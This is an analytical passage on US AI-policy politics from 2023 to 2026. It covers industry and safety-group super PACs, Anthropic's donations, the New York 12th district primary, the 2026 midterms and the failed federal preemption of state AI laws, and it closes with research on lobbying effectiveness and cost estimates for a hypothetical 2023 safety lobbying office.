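While the super PACs were raising money, the industry also got part of what it wanted from the White House. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge "cumbersome" state AI laws. The Revolving Door Project cites Bloomberg's reporting that Andreessen Horowitz helped to shape the order, and that one former official thought the firm's chief lobbyist could veto any AI proposal. Several of the firm's former partners and staff held government posts. Critics had considered the same kind of inside access sinister when Open Philanthropy's fellows had it. As with the fellows, this access could not secure legislation by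 itself. Only Congress could permanently override state laws, so the donors had a reason to spend money on elections even with a friendly administration.

### Meta's separate super PACs

Meta set up its own political committees instead of relying on Leading the Future. By early 2026 it had set aside $65 million for them to elect state officials friendly to AI, according to a New York Times report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The money was for races in states such as Texas and California. Meta also joined Google in backing another committee for California's legislature.

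State legislatures were a sensible target because they were still writing most of the country's AI law after the federal ban failed, and their races cost far less than those for Congress. The $65 million is about two and a half times what Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

This kind of spending was new for Silicon Valley. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, told NPR that the technology industry had previously funded campaigns mainly through executives' personal donations and traditional corporate PACs. She called the new approach "a real experiment".

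### Comparing the two sides' money

In the last quarter of 2023, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying. At that rate, their combined spending for a full year would have been:

2 × $100,000 × 4 = $800,000

Meta spent about 24 times as much on federal lobbying in 2023, and the $100 million announced for Leading the Future was 125 times as much.

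The first ratio exaggerates the difference in lobbying on AI. If, hypothetically, a tenth of Meta's budget went on AI rules, Meta outspent the two groups by about 2.4 to one. The second ratio compares $800,000 for a year of lobbying with a $100 million target for a whole election campaign two years later. Only about half of that $100 million appeared in the 2025 filings. Advocates with no super PAC were spending nothing on elections, so no ratio can express that part of the gap.

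Andreessen Horowitz, the most vocal opponent of AI regulation, spent $950,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, on crypto as well as AI. The two small safety groups were spending at nearly the same rate, and a donor could then have matched the firm for less than $1 million a year. To match it in 2025, the groups would have needed four and a half times what they were spending in 2023.

The ratios are also weak evidence of which side had more money to give. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which put little of its money into AI, spent more in 2023 than Leading the Future's super PACs reported raising in their first seven months.

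## What safety advocates built from 2024 to 2026

In March 2024 Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, announced a super PAC called Americans for AI Safety. He had just left the consulting firm Gladstone AI, which on the same day published a report for the State Department on the dangers of advanced AI. His co-founder, Brendan Steinhauser, was a Republican consultant who had worked with the early Tea Party movement. Beall told VentureBeat that the group had "initial investments" and planned to raise millions within months for a national voter education campaign.

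Safety advocates technically had a super PAC seventeen months before the industry launched Leading the Future. The advocates' PAC seems to have achieved very little, since it plays no visible part in the 2026 elections. The hard part of starting a super PAC is finding donors, since registering one takes little more than a form.

The new advocacy nonprofits lasted longer. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, led Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose backers included Moskovitz and Tuna's advocacy fund. Encode, a youth-led group, was another official sponsor of California's SB 1047. Both groups could ask legislators for votes, which almost nobody had done in early 2023, but neither had the money to defend a politician against a hostile super PAC.

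### Public First

Carson started Public First in late 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Citation Needed's *Networks* describes an advocacy nonprofit and three super PACs, split by party as Leading the Future is.

| Part of the network | What it does | Must it name its donors? |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | Advocacy nonprofit, which campaigns on policy and gives money to the super PACs | No |
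| Public First | Super PAC for both parties, which passes money on | Yes |
| Jobs and Democracy | Super PAC for Democrats, led by Carson | Yes |
| Defending Our Values | Super PAC for Republicans, led by Stewart | Yes |

By June 2026, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Outsiders can't check the nonprofit's figure, but the super PACs have to report their finances. By July they had spent $20.8 million on elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) lists their balances at the end of June, which total about $2.1 million. Leading the Future had $31.5 million in its main account, after sending $20 million to its two party arms.

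### Anthropic's gifts

Anthropic is the only donor the nonprofit has named. It gave $20 million in February 2026, explaining that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards while few organised efforts supported safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). The company wanted openness from developers about their models, tighter export controls on chips, and no preemption of state laws unless Congress passed stronger ones.

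A second $20 million followed on 21 July. If Public First's count in June was right, the total had passed $100 million. Anthropic (2026) also asked for more than it had in February, calling for independent evaluation of dangerous models and, eventually, a way for governments to slow or block their release. These proposals are closer to SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, than to the transparency law he signed a year later.

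Anthropic made both gifts on condition that none of the money went into election campaigns at any level of government. The condition restricts Public First less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can pay for staff, polling and issue advertising, which leaves more of the other donors' money for campaigns. The gifts also help Public First comply with the rule that elections may not be an advocacy nonprofit's main activity. If the limit were half of its spending, $40 million spent on public education would let it spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections.

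Anthropic's executives and staff could give their own money to campaigns. Dario Amodei personally donated $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May, and the money could be used in elections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the company, gave $100,000 to each of the two party super PACs.

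### The hidden donors

The condition on Anthropic's gifts also shows how much of the campaign money is anonymous. In the spring, Transformer worked out that the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. None of that could be Anthropic's, so it must have come from donors whose names the public will never see. Between April and June, the nonprofit sent Jobs and Democracy nearly $10 million more. The two sums total about $15 million, roughly three-quarters of what the super PACs had spent by July.

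Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, was the network's largest named individual donor at the time, with $500,000. He told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is standard in Washington, but that is an awkward defence for a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top policy issue. Some of the money is also hard to trace once it leaves the nonprofit. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a running log of campaign filings, records a $500,000 gift to a separate super PAC that was spending against Saikat Chakrabarti, a House candidate in San Francisco.

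Leading the Future's super PACs named their donors, so the industry's main campaign vehicle was more open than its opponent about who funded it. It was less open about where the money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises reporting that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that one watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

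Campaign Legal Center describes both networks as part of the same effort by a handful of AI developers and investors to shape the rules they will live under through spending. This is at least partly fair about motive, since Anthropic would have to obey the laws it is paying to promote and has views on which ones suit it. But Campaign Legal Center's total for money meant to elect friendly candidates includes Anthropic's contribution, which came with a ban on that use.

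### Smaller groups and individual donors

Other people gave without going through Public First. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections by mid-October. One of these donors, Jacob Eliosoff, runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, belongs to New York's effective altruism community, and gave to both parties. He said he started giving after watching Leading the Future raise money, because he did not want a repeat of 2024, when crypto companies' money had an outsized influence on what candidates said.

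Democratic organisers founded the Guardrails Alliance with support from technology workers. Its super PAC had under $400,000 in the bank at the end of June, but by October the super PAC and its sister nonprofit had raised $11.7 million between them. Some Democrats objected that the alliance was attacking members of their own party and might help Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI.

Meanwhile, the industry's donors were reconsidering their support. Greg Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

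### The New York primary

More AI money went into the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district than into any other race in the cycle. The Manhattan seat was open because Jerry Nadler was leaving. One of the candidates, state assembly member Alex Bores, had written the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future made him its first and biggest target.

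By 19 February its Democratic arm, Think Big, had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Jobs and Democracy responded by spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The later rows of the table below come from the filings listed in *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026).

| Running total in 2026 | Against Bores (Think Big) | For Bores (Jobs and Democracy) |
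|---|---|---|
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $0.45 million |
| 22 May | $3.7 million | $2.5 million |
| 5 June | $6.3 million | $3.5 million |
| 13 June | $6.8 million | $5.7 million |
| 19 June | $8.1 million | $8.3 million |
| 22 June | $8.1 million | $10.8 million |

Bores's supporters trailed his opponents for four months and overtook them only in the last week. About two-thirds of the $10.8 million came after 5 June. On 23 June he lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote.

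Published totals for spending on the race range from about $19 million to $27 million. The totals include the same amount of spending against Bores but different amounts for him.

| Source | For | Against | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Industry's Bid* | $10.8 million | $8.1 million | $18.9 million | The two networks, up to the day before the vote |
| Sledge | About $13.2 million | $8.1 million | $21.3 million | The two networks, whole race |
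| Stan | About $15 million | $8.1 million | About $23 million | The two networks, whole race |
| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million | All pro-safety super PACs, and Leading the Future |

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives only the total of $21.3 million, so the $13.2 million is what remains after subtracting Think Big's spending. The $15 million in Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, looks a little high. By July, Public First's super PACs had spent $15.6 million supporting all Democrats combined, and the filings show at least $1.2 million of that going to three other candidates:

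$15.6 million − $1.2 million = $14.4 million

That is the most Bores can have received from them, unless filings arrived later. The $27 million total in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) is higher because it includes other pro-safety groups. So $21 million is the better figure for the fight between the two networks, and $27 million for all AI-related spending.

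By every count, Bores had more AI money behind him than against him. He may not have had more money overall, because Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put $10 million behind Lasher. Together with what Leading the Future spent attacking Bores, that came to about $18 million, close to what all the pro-safety groups spent.

### How each side read the result

Safety advocates treated the defeat almost as a success. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress. Bores later said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

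Calvin has an obvious interest in people believing that account. The assemblyman was little known and might have risen in the polls anyway as voters learned his name, and more than $13 million of advertising in his favor presumably helped. Still, Leading the Future did not celebrate, and its co-leader Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

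The network had good reason to be quiet, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies he would not take his cues from either. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thought both sides had failed. The industry had not kept a supporter of regulation out of the seat, and Public First could not say it had elected a champion.

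The industry might still have achieved its main aim if the prospect of $8 million of attacks had deterred other politicians from writing AI bills. It did not deter Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who won election to the state senate on the same night, after resisting White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill and campaigning openly against AI super PACs. The deterrent effect is almost impossible to measure, because a politician who privately decided to avoid the subject would leave no record.

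### The November elections

AI super PACs spent about $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to Stan, citing Molly White's tracker. They had spent most of it by the summer. The two main networks put $50.7 million into primaries, and Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

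Leading the Future could have spent far more. It reported having $34 million before the election, spent about $10 million on general election races, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million. Sledge's sources thought it held back because it had realised how unpopular data centres and AI had become. In October Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The network may also have expected to need votes from both parties next year, which would have given it little reason to anger the likely winners.

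Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). Among competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, where it supported the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the network's spending there at $4.8 million, while White counts nearly $4.1 million of AI money, including spending on the primary runoff.

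The swing to the Democrats that night could have beaten Graham even if AI had not been an issue. Democrats also won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932, with only $81,000 of AI money spent against them, and one in Texas, where White lists no AI spending. The nickname may also have helped, since voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures the same night.

### Safe seats and competitive races

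Political groups usually advertise their success by the share of races they won. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how misleading this is with the crypto network Fairshake, which claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White divided the races by how close they had been expected to be. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, and 10 of the 18 that were actually competitive. (Her totals come to 84 of 92, slightly different from the network's own.)

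For the general election, White relies on the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan service that rates how close each race is. According to Citation Needed's *Elections*, she used its ratings from 20 October for the Senate and 23 October for the House. In *Election results*, White counts a race as competitive if Cook rated it as a toss-up or as leaning towards one party. A network achieves its goal if a candidate it supported wins or one it opposed loses.

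By the morning after the election, news organisations had called twelve competitive races in which crypto or AI money had been spent. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side the industries backed had lost nine. But most of the money came from crypto, including $64 million in Ohio, and some of the AI money came from a conservative group outside the two AI networks. Those networks had spent money in only five of the twelve races.

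| Race | Network | Spending | Goal achieved in November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.1 million or more for Darline Graham (R) | No |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | No |
| Colorado 8th | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Yes |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in his primary | Yes |
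| Alabama 2nd | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | No |

Public First achieved its goal in two of three races, and Leading the Future in neither of two. Leading the Future had backed the Republican Aaron Flint in one more race, in Montana's 1st district, which was still too close to call.

Party could explain most of this apparent victory for the safety side. Four of the five Republicans lost, so anyone who bet against the Republican each time would have predicted four of the five results without knowing anything about AI. Public First did better mainly because it had spent against a Republican in Colorado. It supported a Republican in Alabama, and he lost even though his party had redrawn the district in its own favour.

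By the summer, 25 of the 26 candidates Leading the Future had supported in completed primaries had won. Public First had supported candidates in eleven primaries, and all of them except Bores had won. Many of those wins were easy. Leading the Future spent $292,000 supporting Val Hoyle, a sitting congresswoman in Oregon who took 78% of the vote. Public First spent $808,000 supporting Kevin Hern, the strong favourite for a Senate nomination in Oklahoma.

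Counting dollars instead of races changes the picture for Public First. It had won ten races out of eleven, but roughly $13 million of the $20.8 million its super PACs had spent by July went to the one candidate who lost:

$13.2 million ÷ $20.8 million = 63%

Leading the Future does very well on the same calculation, because its biggest expense was opposing Bores and he lost, so it achieved its goal by White's definition. But that definition doesn't take into account who won instead, and the winner in New York had co-sponsored the law that made Bores a target. For a group trying to change policy, the winner's support for that law matters more than which candidate holds the seat.

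Safety advocates' own claims about November need the same scrutiny. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although it had also backed Republicans who lost. *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026) presented the Senate results as a victory for the Future of Life Institute's side. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Tomorrow Together, a political committee that supports rules for AI and data centres, had won all six races it spent in. Like Fairshake's 92%, that record is uninformative unless we know how many of the races were close.

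Hiscott and Hendrycks were more careful about the cause. They cited a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people said the same about corruption and the cost of living. Earlier in the year, AI had ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in a Blue Rose Research survey. Voters can agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it and still vote on other issues. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concluded that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But he thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely because Democrats would now control Congress.

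## Whether lobbyists and campaign money would have mattered in 2023

American donors could have paid for an AI safety lobby in 2023 but didn't. How much that mattered depends on what lobbyists and campaign contributions achieve, which political scientists have mostly found to be less than people assume.

### How often lobbying changes policy

*Lobbying and Policy Change*, by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), provides the broadest evidence. They picked organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, weighted towards the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had worked on. The resulting 98 issues ranged from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years. Earlier research had concentrated on famous fights,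 which are more likely to have ended in a policy change.

Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, and on 58 it had still not changed after four. Of the 40 issues where policy had changed by then, 27 saw significant changes and 13 saw modest ones. The side with more money won about half the time.

| Resource | How often the side with more of it won |
|---|---|
| Allies among committee leaders or senior department officials | 56% |
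| Former officials working as lobbyists | 55% |
| Lobbying spending | 52% |
| Campaign contributions | 47% |
| Allies in the White House or the congressional leadership | 45% |

None of these figures differs from a coin toss by more than chance would explain. But they don't show that lobbying is useless, because the two sides usually had similar resources. Rich companies often worked alongside poor citizens' groups, and a strong push by one side tended to mobilise the other. One side had a large overall advantage on only 19 issues. The better-resourced side won six of the seven where it was defending existing policy, but only five of the twelve where it wanted a change.

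Baumgartner and colleagues also estimated the effect of resources with other factors held constant. For a side that wanted change, moving from the bottom fifth to the top fifth in resources relative to its opponents raised the chance of at least a modest change within two years from 17% to 32%. After four years, the advantage had disappeared. The president's position mattered more, as the chance of change within two years fell from 24% to 6% if the administration defended existing policy.

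Other researchers are less sure that money matters so little. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) cites the political scientist Martin Gilens's finding that a small group of established interests affects which policies the government adopts. Both findings can be true if total spending cancels out while a few well-placed groups still affect policy. The answer also depends on how researchers measure influence. In *Lobbying Influence*, Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021) surveyed 312 organisations and others involved in Swiss energy policy, and found that more money went with more influence by some measures but not by others.

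*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four newer experiments that tested lobbyists' briefings directly, working with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. In the first, a disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans' bills briefed some randomly chosen legislators, and a staff member of the legislature's veterans' caucus gave others the same information. The staff member's briefings raised the share of legislators who put their names to a bill by about four percentage points, while the campaigner's had no detectable effect. In the other three experiments, a college's lobbyist or the head of a trade association sent legislators information and asked for supportive tweets, again with no detectable effect.

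One briefing or a couple of emails about a bill already under way is a weak test of lobbying, because lobbyists can also help write a bill or find its sponsor. However, the first experiment supports the view that safety advocates already had influence by other means. A Horizon fellow working in a senator's office is more like the caucus staff member than the campaigner, even if an outside funder pays the fellow's salary.

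### What campaign money buys

Campaign donors get better meetings. In the summer of 2013, Kalla and Broockman ran an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical (*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*). The group asked 191 House members from one party to meet local supporters, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. It told a randomly chosen third of the offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents.

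| Who the office offered | Told "donors" | Told "constituents" |
|---|---|---|
| The member or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior person | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

The 12.5% is eight offices out of 64, and the 2.4% is three out of 127. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, but its exact size is uncertain. Being a donor made a meeting with someone important more likely, but did not raise the chance of getting a meeting at all. The experiment did not show whether access changes votes. Only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups.

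A later study by Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, used freedom of information requests to test municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors had better access. But a clerk gives up much less by answering a records request than a member of Congress does by giving someone half an hour.

Spending money to persuade voters looks even less promising, at least in general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate was that letters, phone calls and doorstep visits had zero effect on whom people voted for. Campaigns could sometimes change minds months before the election, but the effect wore off before people voted. The evidence on television and online advertising was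 thinner.

They did find that campaigns persuaded people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't follow a party label. That helps explain why the AI super PACs spent so much on primaries in 2026. A super PAC may also influence politicians who merely fear its advertisements, as the crypto industry hoped Fairshake would. Experiments on voters cannot measure this effect.

### How the ban on state AI laws failed in 2025

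In the summer of 2025, safety advocates won a fight in Congress with almost no campaign money. The House had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, tied the ban to federal grants for AI and broadband to satisfy the Byrd Rule, which keeps matters unrelated to the budget out of such bills. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), this backfired. Opponents warned that states with AI laws could lose access to all $42 billion of the broadband programme, not just the $500 million of new money for AI.

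Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reported that, by the last weekend of June, 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed the ban. More than 100 consumer and children's groups also opposed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation says it helped organise the coalition.

On Sunday 29 June, the coalition nearly lost Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the ban's loudest Republican critic, when she agreed with Cruz on a five-year version meant to exempt state laws protecting children online and performers' likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis that night showing that the new text might not protect those laws. On Monday, advocacy groups took the analysis to Senate leaders. Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster, and Mike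 Davis, a conservative activist, reportedly began calling Blackburn's office. She abandoned the deal that evening, and early on Tuesday the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The margin makes the result look safer than it was, because Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once he saw that he had lost. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove it, four Republicans would be enough. A few senators therefore decided the outcome, and in that situation a few people with the right contacts can make a difference.

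Republican staff and conservative technology lobbyists gave Bannon and Davis nearly all the credit for the ban's defeat. Davis had gone on Bannon's show to urge viewers to call their senators. Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* reports that Davis also texted President Trump to advise him to stay neutral. Trump's advisers disagreed, and Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) notes that he never said anything specific about the ban. His silence may have mattered as much as anyone's phone calls, because the administration's side wins so often.

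Transformer also gives the safety groups a good deal of credit, naming Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI. But it regards the vote as more a victory over technology companies than a victory for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to accept a ban once she thought it exempted children and musicians, and Transformer bet that a ban covering only rules on extreme risks would have passed. This account of her motives seems right, and safety advocates won because they had powerful allies who cared about other things.

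The episode is decent evidence that a small lobbying staff would have been useful in 2023. LawAI's analysis mattered because other groups could put it in front of senators within a day, and safety advocates had almost nobody to do that in early 2023. The episode is much weaker evidence that such a staff could have passed a law. Opponents of the ban only had to keep the existing rules, while advocates in 2023 wanted new ones, which Baumgartner and colleagues found much harder to get. The episode is no evidence that campaign money would have helped, because neither AI super PAC network existed when it happened.

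### Where preemption stands

Supporters of preemption immediately said they would try again. In November 2025 Trump openly joined them, demanding "one Federal Standard" and telling Congress to put it in the annual defence bill or pass it separately. Republican leaders left it out of the defence bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. This fight was in some ways harder for opponents of preemption than the one in July, because the president had taken a side and Leading the Future was already raising money. Trump then turned to his December order, which could not repeal state laws.

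By mid-2026, Congress was offering to keep rules on extreme risk that it had earlier been ready to give up. Blackburn's deal would have kept state protections for children and performers while blocking other state AI rules for five years. The draft from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, which safety groups rejected, would have kept the strongest rules on advanced AI and overridden many others.

Congress had still not overridden state AI laws by the November 2026 elections. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027. Until then, Republicans could try again to attach preemption to a must-pass bill, as they did with the defence bill a year earlier. After that, a plain ban on state laws looks very unlikely, but a deal that trades preemption for concessions does not. Trahan is a Democrat, companies still want one set of rules, and any bill would need either Trump's signature or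 enough votes to override his veto.

### The cost of ten lobbyists and a PAC

A serious lobbying office in 2023 would have been cheap by the standards of AI safety funding. The estimate below assumes that each lobbyist costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office costs. It also includes five people to write briefings, handle the press and run the office, at the Center for AI Policy's average cost per employee.

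| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Ten lobbyists at $250,000 | $2.5 million |
| Five other staff at $160,000 | $0.8 million |
| Total | $3.3 million |

The result depends more on the number of support staff than on the lobbyists' pay. At $500,000 per lobbyist, the total rises to $5.8 million. The Center for AI Policy had four other employees for each lobbyist, and an office built that way would need 40 support staff:

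(10 × $250,000) + (40 × $160,000) = $8.9 million

A plausible range is therefore $3 million to $9 million a year. The lower figure is more realistic for 2023, because no safety group could have found 50 suitable people that quickly. Baumgartner and colleagues found that the average trade association in their study spent $1.26 million on lobbying in about 2000 (roughly $2.2 million in 2023 prices), while the average citizens' group spent $178,000. Ten lobbyists would have been a large team for a cause of this kind, but much smaller than Meta's.

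A modest PAC would have added little. With $500,000 to give fifty candidates the maximum, and perhaps $200,000 for staff and legal compliance over two years, the combined budget for 2023 and 2024 would be:

(2 × $3.3 million) + $0.7 million = $7.3 million

The Open Philanthropy Action Fund spent $136 million in those two years, so the lobbying office would have cost about 5% of that. The PAC's money would have had to come from about a hundred individuals, which might have been harder to arrange than the larger sum for the lobbying office.

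Advocates could also have started more cheaply by hiring outside lobbyists. The Future of Life Institute was paying Dentons about $160,000 a year for a team of four. Three contracts of that size would have provided a dozen experienced, registered lobbyists for under $500,000 a year, though all of them would have had other clients.

### How long the team would have needed

Money would not have produced a useful team at once. The Center for AI Policy started in June 2023 and published its model bill ten months later. A better-funded group could have hired people who already knew congressional staff and could have started calling them within weeks. But they would have needed something to ask for, and Luke Muehlhauser's April 2023 list shows how little was ready. Even taking six months to hire a team and another six to agree on a bill would have been quick.

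A team first funded when ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 would therefore have been working properly by about the end of 2023. To be ready for Sam Altman's testimony in May 2023, it would have had to start in the spring of 2022, before most of Congress was interested in the subject. Green-Lowe describes the spring of 2023 as the wasted opportunity, but on this timetable the more avoidable loss came in the following year, when the industry was organising and the advocates had only a few people to respond.

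Lobbying is slow even after a team is in place. On 62 of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues studied, people had been lobbying before the study's first two-year period and continued after it. In one case, health professionals spent many years lobbying for insurers to cover hearing tests for babies. In 1999 they got 22 state grants of about $150,000 each, which they saw as a first step.

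### What the team could have done

The Center for AI Policy had no more than two lobbyists and averaged about four congressional meetings a week. At the same rate, ten lobbyists could have held about 20 meetings a week, or 1,000 a year, enough for roughly two visits to every member's office or ten to each of the 100 most important offices.

Lobbyists' most valuable task would have been to turn lawmakers' interest into bills. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had a licensing framework but no bill, and Jeff Alstott of RAND had a detailed licensing plan. No professional lobbyist seems to have connected the two efforts and then looked for more sponsors. Blumenthal chaired a Judiciary subcommittee, and allies at that level were the only resource associated with success in most of the comparisons Baumgartner and colleagues made between whole sides of an issue, though the association was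 weak.

The team could also have kept in touch with members of Congress such as Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte while their doubts about strict rules were growing. Regular visits might not have changed either man's mind, but both would have heard an answer to the industry's arguments while they were still forming their views.

Ten people could not have matched the industry's numbers in 2024, when more than 3,000 lobbyists worked on AI in some way, and they might have prompted some of those lobbyists to get involved earlier. Baumgartner and colleagues found that when one side of an issue had a lot of resources, the other side usually did too, which supports Anton Leicht's worry about provoking opponents. But as Green-Lowe argued, most of those opponents were already in Washington, so the likely effect was that they would react sooner, rather than that new opponents would appear.

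Even with this team, Congress would probably not have passed a binding AI law in 2023, because each party controlled one chamber and most lobbying campaigns change nothing within two years. A more realistic aim for 2023 and 2024 was a small law giving the AI Safety Institute a legal basis, so that it did not depend on the next president to exist.

The PAC would have had less to do, because no federal general election took place between November 2022 and November 2024, and the first congressional primaries of the cycle were in March 2024. In 2023 it could have given early money to members who were interested in AI, and the CREDO Action experiment suggests this would have helped its donors meet members instead of junior staff. It could not have punished anyone at the polls for another year. It would also have had few allies who needed protection, because Leading the Future did not start threatening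 supporters of AI regulation until August 2025.

### Why 2026 is an imperfect guide

AI mattered much less to voters in 2023 than in 2026, so what campaign money did in 2026 is a poor guide to what it could have done in 2023. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2026 NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI less favourably, on balance, than the immigration enforcement agency ICE. A candidate in 2026 could gain votes by standing up to AI companies. In 2023 there was little public anger about AI for a super PAC to use, so it would have had to create that anger first.

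Much of that anger still has little to do with catastrophe. The same article cites a 2025 survey in which existential risk ranked last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group. In 2026, public hostility to data centres helped candidates whom safety groups liked, but advocates could not have counted on it in 2023.

Both sides also spent heavily in 2026, so the results, including the New York primary, don't show what a few hundred thousand dollars would have done for a friendly member of Congress with no AI super PAC opposing them. The national swing to the Democrats makes the November results even harder to interpret.

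Voters' indifference would have made campaign advertising less useful in 2023 than it was in 2026. But lobbyists would have faced fewer opponents and found members of Congress who had not yet made up their minds.
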